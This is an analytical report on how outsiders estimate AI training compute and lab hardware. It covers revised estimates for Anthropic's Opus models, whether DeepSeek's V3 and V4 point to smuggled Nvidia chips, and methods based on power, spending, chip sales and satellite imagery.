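Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes and AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain. He reached that figure without using benchmark scores.

He started from the hardware, assuming that Anthropic had pretrained the first of these models in late 2024 with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at twice the 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about three months to perform 3 × 10^26 operations. He estimated that the best model to train with that much compute would have about 650 billion active parameters.

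Nesov then calculated that a model of this size would cost Anthropic about $0.57 per million input tokens to run on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, compared with the $5 Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8. After allowing for output tokens, which cost more, and cached input, which costs less, he arrived at a gross margin of 83 to 84%. SemiAnalysis had reported a margin of over 80%, which seemed to support the estimate.

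The margin was weaker confirmation than it looked, because the cost of processing input depends on the model's size divided by the chips' utilisation. A model with 650 billion active parameters at 60% utilisation costs the same to run as one with 325 billion at 30%, so an analyst can't tell from the price which of the two the developer has.

After the disclosure, Nesov revised his assumptions in a reply to backslashN:

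| Assumption about Opus 4 models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when answering users | 60 to 70% | about 40% |

The architecture formula shows how much these changes matter:

Before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

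After: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

No single assumption changed by more than a factor of about two, but together the changes reduced the total by a factor of four. The hardware-based estimate gives the same result, because half as many chips running at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations in the same time.

Nesov chose the assumptions behind the new figure to fit under Anthropic's limit, so the figure isn't an independent estimate. Other combinations of assumptions would also fit, including some with far less compute. He also cut his forecast for Anthropic's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10^27 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^27. Estimates that share assumptions tend to be wrong together, so an analyst can't treat them as separate pieces of evidence.

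Forum users also disagreed about which model the figure described. Nesov had guessed that Opus 4.8 came from the same pretraining run as Opus 4.0. Others objected that Anthropic had changed how its models split text into tokens between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and that it had cut the input price from $15 to $5 per million tokens by Opus 4.5, which suggested a smaller model. Nesov replied that developers can adapt an existing model to a new way of splitting text, and that newer chips could explain the lower price. If the critics were right, a good estimate for Opus 4.0 would still have been wrong for its successors.

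### How an estimate from performance would have done

An estimate based on capability evidence would probably have been no more accurate. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, 机器之心 gives scores of 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 169.9 for Fable 5, which came out 16 months later. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds roughly 10 points, Fable 5 used about 870 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Taking 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about 3 × 10^28 FLOP for Fable 5.

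An analyst would have to correct this figure for better training methods. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, the figure falls to 2.7 × 10^27. At MIRI's rate of 20-fold a year, it falls to 5.4 × 10^26.

Anthropic hasn't said how much compute Fable 5 took. Nesov now uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure. If that is right, the two corrected estimates are too high by factors of 9 and 1.8. If Fable 5 is one of the models under 10^26, they are too high by factors of at least 27 and 5.

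Anthropic's spending would have misled an analyst even more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, $10 billion would pay for about 140 such runs. But Anthropic's spending also covers running models for customers, experiments, synthetic data and every other use of chips, so the total puts almost no useful limit on the size of a single run.

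### What Anthropic left open

The disclosure doesn't say which models are below the limit. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest recent models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the limit, and possibly Opus 5.0. If he is right, his original figure for the Opus 4 models was at least three times too high. The word "most" refers to models rather than pretraining runs. A developer can build several models from one run, so that majority may come from only a few large runs.

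"Considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP also sets no lower limit. It could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24, which are on opposite sides of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. IT之家 also reports that McCandlish expected a 10^25 threshold to cover more Claude models than the current American one, so some of the models under 10^26 are presumably above 10^25.

Anthropic's totals include post-training, but the European Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. A model whose own training run used less than 10^26 FLOP could therefore exceed that threshold under the Commission's method.

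The disclosure is Anthropic's own statement and omits the chip-hours, token counts and logs that an inspector would need to recalculate the total. Anthropic knows the true figures, so its statement is more informative than any outside guess. But it also had reasons to publish them, because they supported its argument that regulators should not rely on a 10^26 threshold alone and made its engineers look efficient. An analyst can reasonably adopt the limit as the best available information, but a regulator who had to prove a particular model's compute would still need to ask for the records.

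### Do the errors lean one way?

Most of the known errors are overestimates. Five of the seven results in Epoch AI's table were too high. The forecast for Llama 3.1 405B and the 10^26 figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also too high, and Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models probably was too. One plausible reason is that analysts who estimate from performance don't always correct fully for better methods. Another is that analysts who start from hardware may assume that the developer used more of its chips on one run, or ran them in a faster format, than it did.

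The sample is small and lopsided. Both main disclosures came from Anthropic. According to McCandlish, the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it doesn't know their figures. If it does, estimates for other companies may be closer to the truth. The models with full published details are mostly open-weight, and most of those in Epoch AI's table took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.

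Developers choose which errors in outside estimates to correct. A company can gain a reputation for efficiency by correcting an overestimate, while correcting an underestimate could cause it legal trouble. Overestimates are therefore more likely to become public, whether or not they are more common.

Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, may be an underestimate that nobody has corrected. It was apparently based on the model's benchmark scores. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov reasoned from hardware that OpenAI had pretrained GPT-4.5 on about 100,000 H100s, possibly with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times Epoch AI's estimate. He gave the same figure for xAI's Grok-3. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI, was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, only about 1.5 times his.

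The two methods gave roughly similar estimates when both relied on hardware, but different ones when one relied on test scores. A later comparison with GPT-5 showed that GPT-4.5 scored poorly for such a large model, so an estimate based on its scores could easily be too low. But Nesov's hardware-based estimates for Anthropic's models later proved too high, and the one for GPT-4.5 may have been too high as well. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute.

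## Can a strong model show that a lab has undeclared chips?

A fivefold overestimate of training compute does little harm in a research database, but it matters more if officials use it to decide whether a company has chips that US law should have prevented it from getting. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023.

Whether a lab's chips are lawful depends on their type, when the lab got them and where they are. The US Commerce Department controls which AI chips companies may ship to China, and its rules have changed several times. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates* that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before there were any restrictions. Nvidia later made the H800 and the H20 to comply with successive rules, and by January 2025 Chinese labs could buy only the H20. A year later, according to Reuters'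 *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the rules barred shipments of Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, to China. President Trump had decided to allow sales of the second most advanced, the H200, but shipments had stalled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, describes officials' concern that a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries.

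DeepSeek has no general duty to tell US officials what chips it owns, so a chip isn't unlawful merely because the lab didn't declare it. To use a strong model as evidence of unlawful chips, an official has to estimate the training compute from the model's performance, convert that estimate into a number of chips by assuming how long the training took, and show that the lab couldn't have obtained that many chips lawfully.

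### Why V3 and R1 raised suspicion

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. The lab's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3's performance as comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first released six months before V3, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, matching it in December 2024 would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at the disputed rate of 60-fold a year, it would have taken 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

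DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. To perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, it would have needed about 9,000 H800s. Without a correction for better methods, the estimate would have been about 22,000. Anyone who trusted either estimate would have concluded that DeepSeek was hiding most of its cluster.

### Checking V3's published figures

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to test its account with both of the standard formulas. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

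6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The lab also reported 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training. Patel and colleagues note that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but a slower connection to other chips. At its 16-bit peak speed, the reported hours could have yielded:

(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The implied utilisation is 33%, which is normal for a large training run. It rises to 35% if the calculation includes only the 2.664 million hours of pretraining. Most of the remaining hours went to training V3 on longer passages, which the 14.8 trillion tokens don't include.

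However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's peak speed. Measured against that speed, utilisation was only about 17%. Since the run mixed formats, the most appropriate figure is between the two. If DeepSeek had left most of its chip-hours out of the total, the implied utilisation would have been suspiciously high.

The reported figures are therefore consistent with each other. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but the token count and the chip-hours come from DeepSeek alone. A lab that understated both by the same proportion would pass this consistency check. If the reported chip-hours are true, the chips couldn't have performed more than 2 × 10^25 operations, even at their full 8-bit speed.

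A January 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to the Commerce Secretary adds little to the evidence for DeepSeek's training figure. It cites internal Nvidia records that also put V3's training at 2.788 million H800-hours, but the quoted sentence matches one in the abstract of DeepSeek's own report almost word for word, so Nvidia's staff may have copied it. According to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, also said the records showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. That supports the view that V3 did well because DeepSeek used its chips efficiently.

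### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The figures for V3 describe one training run and don't show how many chips DeepSeek owned or how much compute its experiments used. The technical report gives a cost of $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. The excluded work can be substantial. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek took several months to develop one of its main innovations, a form of attention that needs less memory.

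Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They said the lab had many more H20s on order and put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading, and kept them in more than one place. SemiAnalysis refers readers to its own commercial model of the chip market for details, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

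The estimate doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figures for V3, because a lab with 10,000 H800s can train a model on 2,048 of them and use the others for something else. It does undermine the idea that DeepSeek was a cheap operation. Some readers, though, took it as a refutation of DeepSeek's account. Tom's Hardware wrote in *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* that the estimate undermined the idea that the lab had trained its models with dramatically less investment than its rivals.

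The estimated 10,000 H100s raise a more serious legal question, because Nvidia made the H800 for customers who couldn't buy the H100. But the estimate may be wrong, and it covers chips that DeepSeek had "access to", which could include chips in other countries.

The original R1 paper gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek left it out because it would have shown that the lab had more chips than its public image suggested. The omission is weak evidence, since most developers withhold such figures. By DeepSeek's own account, R1 didn't need many chips. DeepSeek released a table of training costs when *Nature* published a version of the paper in September 2025. The table lists about 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, an early version, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The cluster that trained V3 could have supplied all of those hours in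 about three days. The total is about 5% of V3's chip-hours, which suggests that the outside estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, was too high.

Patel and colleagues also offered explanations that don't involve hidden chips. Training methods were improving quickly across the industry, reasoning models were a new area in which small amounts of compute still brought large gains, and some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

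### The Blackwell allegations

In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported, citing six unnamed people, that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips smuggled into China through other countries.

Alleyne's (2025) *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek* reported that Nvidia called the smuggling claims "far-fetched". Its position was less categorical than that, since, according to The Decoder, the company said it had no evidence of the data centers described in the article but followed up on any report of smuggling. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* carried a denial from DeepSeek, which reportedly said it was using H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. PhoneArena is a phone news site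 and not a strong source for this, and DeepSeek didn't reply when Reuters asked about the allegations two months later.

Reuters was following up a statement by a senior Trump administration official, who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. A government can have intelligence that it won't reveal, so the statement deserves some weight. But outsiders can't tell whether the official had separate evidence or was relying on the same sources as The Information.

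Neither claim was inferred from the model's performance, since DeepSeek hadn't released the model yet and there were no public test scores. The sources claimed to know about the hardware itself, so they could name a type of chip and a location, which an analyst could not have inferred from benchmark scores.

The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. This makes the allegation harder to test, because a release with no trace of Blackwells would fit the official's account and DeepSeek's denial equally well.

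### What the V4 release added

DeepSeek released a preview of V4, presumably the model in question, in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab's technical report, states that V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for its pretraining, which is three times V3's figure and 3% below the European threshold.

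The chip-hours for V3 allowed a second calculation, but the V4 report's sections on infrastructure and pretraining give neither the chip-hours nor the type of chip, so nobody outside DeepSeek can calculate the utilisation. According to the report, the lab tested one of its methods on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said V4-Flash, the smaller version, was partly trained on its chips, and that DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had also used Nvidia's. Quartz (2026) also reported that the split between Nvidia and Huawei chips was unknown.

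The architecture estimate can still show whether DeepSeek needed Blackwells. The table assumes 35% utilisation of each chip's 16-bit peak, roughly the rate achieved in training V3, and a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for a Blackwell B200.

| Chips | Number | Time to pretrain V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| H800s, as many as DeepSeek reported for V3 | 2,048 | 158 days |
| H800s, as many as SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had | 10,000 | 32 days |
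| B200s, as an example of "several thousand" | 4,000 | 36 days |

About 16 months passed between the releases of V3 and V4, so any of these clusters could have trained V4 in time. The real run would probably have been slower on the older chips, because V4-Pro has more than twice as many total parameters as V3 and needs more memory. DeepSeek also needed chips for experiments, post-training and serving users. But even at half the utilisation, 10,000 H800s would have taken only about two months. V4's size is therefore not evidence for the Blackwell allegation, although it is compatible with it.

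Test scores don't help much either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated V4-Pro soon after its release and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). If efficiency improved sixfold a year, V4-Pro would have needed about 30% of GPT-5's training compute, but OpenAI hasn't published how much compute GPT-5 used.

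The result also depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. In CAISI's own tests, V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public benchmark, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. An official who relied on public benchmarks would therefore have compared V4-Pro with a stronger and more recent model, and probably overestimated V4-Pro's compute.

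An observer also can't identify a model's training hardware from the chips the finished model runs on. CAISI ran V4-Pro on H200s and B200s, and Huawei says the model also runs on its Ascend chips.

### Rival explanations

A strong model from a lab with limited access to chips has at least five possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Public evidence about DeepSeek | Evidence that would test it |
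|---|---|---|
| Efficient methods | Detailed technical reports and downloadable models | Other labs repeat the methods and measure how much compute they save |
| Distillation from US models | Allegations by OpenAI, Anthropic and a US official | The US companies' records of who queried their models and how heavily |
| Lawfully held chips | Reported purchases of A100s before the controls; published use of H800s | Dated sales records, compared with the lab's inventory |
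| Chips rented abroad | Reports about Chinese developers in general | Cloud companies' customer records and job logs |
| Smuggled chips | Unnamed sources in the press and the US government | Suppliers' records and an inspection that identifies the chips on site |

A strong model is weaker evidence of a large cluster when there is evidence that the lab used efficient methods or distillation. The official who spoke to Reuters alleged that DeepSeek had used Blackwells and had probably distilled American models. Both may be true, but the more V4's performance depended on distillation, the less evidence it provides about DeepSeek's chips.

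Even a perfect estimate of training compute couldn't show whether a lab bought its chips lawfully, rented them in Malaysia or received them from a smuggler, because an H100 performs the same operations in each case.

A model's performance could still be evidence of undeclared chips if the model needed more compute than all the lab's lawful chips could have supplied. At 35% utilisation, 10,000 H800s could have performed about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in the 16 months before V4's release, 15 times what V4-Pro's pretraining required. An official would need a reliable count of the lawful chips and would have to show that no plausible combination of better methods and distillation could have brought the required compute below what those chips could supply. Even then, the extra compute might have come from rented chips.

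An unremarkable model is no more reliable as evidence that a lab has no undeclared chips. The lab could be using smuggled chips badly, or using them only to answer customers' questions.

### How enforcers have built their cases

The chip-smuggling cases that US prosecutors have described publicly start with the chips. In a joint statement of November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the current administration. The statement doesn't mention DeepSeek.

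The account does not rely on evidence from model performance, and its main subject is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected the company on site with Singaporean police and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

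Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. This is a marked change from "far-fetched", though it concerns smuggling in general. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (AP, 2026) adds that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

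The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He demanded that Nvidia preserve all related documents and correspondence (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such records could help to distinguish lawful sales from diversion, which no benchmark can do.

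The lack of a public case against DeepSeek is weak evidence that the allegations are false. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source as saying that cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that some of the department's investigators turned to the FBI. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which subjects foreign companies to special export restrictions, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel's approval doesn't prove that DeepSeek used smuggled chips, since the government can list a company for other reasons.

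EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a rule tightening controls on overseas access to advanced computing took effect on November 19, 2026. Investigators may therefore need to establish both whether and when a lab used chips abroad.

Chinese chips will make inferences from performance even harder. A group that includes Huawei post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Pretraining is a much larger job, but The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes plans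 to make Huawei's chips the main training hardware for the lab's next model. If that happens, even proof that V5 took far more compute than V4 would not imply that DeepSeek had obtained more American chips.

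## What can outsiders learn about a lab's hardware without its records?

Outsiders can also estimate how many chips a developer has without testing its models or seeing its records, because hundreds of thousands of AI chips cost billions of dollars, need hundreds of megawatts of electricity and fill buildings that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) combines evidence from company accounts, power figures and images to estimate the computing capacity of five leading developers.

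Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, counts as 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66.

### Power

OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that no other frontier lab has disclosed its capacity over time in this way. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into chips in four steps:

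1. Estimate how much of the power goes to computing equipment. OpenAI didn't state whether its figure included cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10% chance that it did, in which case the true figure would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After also allowing for rounding and reporting errors, the central estimate is 1,950 megawatts (MW).
2. Estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year matched Nvidia's sales, with a delay of about three months between sale and use.
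3. Divide the power among the chips. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090.
4. Convert each type of chip into H100-equivalents and add them up.

The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It depends on the mix of chips because newer chips do more computation per watt. The same 1,950 MW could run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.4 million H100s.

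The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic at the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents, assuming about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing capacity per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips.

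### Spending and contracts

If analysts know what a developer pays for cloud computing, they can divide that by the price of renting a chip for a year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI estimated a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year and a price of $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

The spending rate is itself an estimate, because press reports gave only annual totals ($2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025) and Epoch AI had to infer how quickly spending was rising at the turn of the year.

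For OpenAI, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000. The evidence for Anthropic also conflicts. The company reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but according to the leaked memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them.

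Press reports of spending have proved accurate in at least one case. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cited reports in May that Anthropic's compute spending would rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The company's filing for its stock market listing later gave $8.945 billion for the two quarters together, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A bill from one supplier is less useful because a lab may have others. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* put Anthropic's Amazon bill at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025, when Anthropic was also renting chips from Google.

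The rental price can introduce a larger error than the spending figure. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. If the chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. An analyst who applied Anthropic's estimated 2024 price to that contract would overestimate the number of chips by a factor of 2.3.

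Contracts also describe capacity that may not exist for years. *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026) reported a commitment of more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 GW, but the target for 2026 was only about 1 GW of Trainium chips. Totals for all of Anthropic's commitments don't show how many chips it can use today, and the published totals differ. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used a much lower figure than the roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

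A supplier's accounts sometimes show how much of a contract has started. Meta signed a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $2 billion, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10% of it. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the full rate.

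### Chip sales

For companies that own their chips, analysts can start from the manufacturers' sales. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a public database that Epoch builds from financial reports and company disclosures. From such data, it estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Not all of those chips were running. Manufacturers record a sale when they deliver the hardware, which may then spend months in storage or installation. Heating problems delayed many GB200 installations in early 2025. CoreWeave reported in May that installation took about three months, and cut that to weeks later in the year. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's chips, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, were operating.

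Epoch AI then has to estimate how many of Google's chips served Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab. Google has said that its cloud business used about half of its machine-learning compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's work, including running its models for customers, used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. That gives 1.58 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that these shares involve significant guesswork. The estimate for Meta's AI lab has the same weakness, because Meta doesn't disclose how many of its chips it uses to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

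Sales figures are even less useful for identifying who uses the chips when the buyer rents them out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than its central estimate for the entire fleet of any of the five labs at the end of 2025. But Google rents TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, so an analyst can't assume that DeepMind gets them.

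### Satellite images and permits

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Permits for construction or backup generators may also give the planned capacity. Suppose a permit describes a 300 MW site. If cooling and other overheads add 30% to the power used for computing, about 230 MW is left for the chips. That could supply 159,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the performance of about 280,000 H100s. Analysts still need sales records or a company statement to find out which chips are inside.

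Satellite images are especially useful for dating an expansion. SpaceX has disclosed how many chips its Colossus data centers near Memphis contain, but not exactly when each group started running. Epoch AI judged from satellite images that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI lab, has the narrowest range of the five because SpaceX disclosed the chip counts and most of the chips are at two known sites.

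Researchers can also use site estimates to check estimates based on power or spending. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably all or nearly all for Anthropic. Another Amazon site in Mississippi had about 200,000, though it is less certain that Anthropic has exclusive use of it. Those figures are consistent with a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents for Anthropic, because it also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

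In one case, analysts could connect a site to a particular training run. Epoch AI used satellite images and an outside estimate of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate that GPT-4.5's cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It also estimated that they ran for 90 to 165 days, which gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Within those ranges, Epoch AI's other estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, implies utilisation of at most 21%. This strengthens the case that the lower figure was an underestimate, provided that OpenAI used the whole cluster for the run.

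### Capacity and use

Capacity is the compute a developer's chips could perform. A compute threshold applies to the compute the developer used for one model, which may be a small fraction of its capacity.

Suppose a developer has 500,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and they average 40% utilisation:

(5 × 10^5) × (7.776 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

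A training run just under 10^26 FLOP would have used less than 7% of that capacity. An analyst who knew the exact number of chips still couldn't tell whether the developer had done one run of 10^27 FLOP or several below 10^26 FLOP.

The table applies the same assumptions to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The last column shows how long each developer's whole fleet would have needed to reach California's threshold.

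| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.8 days |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.4 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.9 days |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 4.6 days |

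All five could easily have crossed the threshold, even at the low end of their ranges. Yet Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Assuming that Anthropic's end-of-2025 fleet spent 90 days on a single model would have given an estimate of 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 37 times too high for those models. Nesov assumed a smaller cluster when estimating compute for the Opus 4 models and came much closer.

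Other developers have also used much less than their full capacity for their largest runs. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and announced that it would train frontier models there. The largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, but GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Growth in a developer's hardware therefore doesn't imply that its next model will take more compute.

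Utilisation adds uncertainty because outsiders usually can't observe it. Epoch AI doesn't estimate it, and counts a rented chip as available even when it is idle. Parekh, in *AI*, reports secondhand that Colossus 1 ran at 11% utilisation, compared with 40% or more at other developers. At 11%, the 500,000 chips in the example would perform 4.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days instead of 1.6 × 10^27.

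### Where the compute goes

The best-documented breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used documents OpenAI had shown to investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute and about $1.8 billion on inference. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, a period chosen to allow for the delay between training and release.

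| OpenAI's cloud compute, 2024 | Approximate spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

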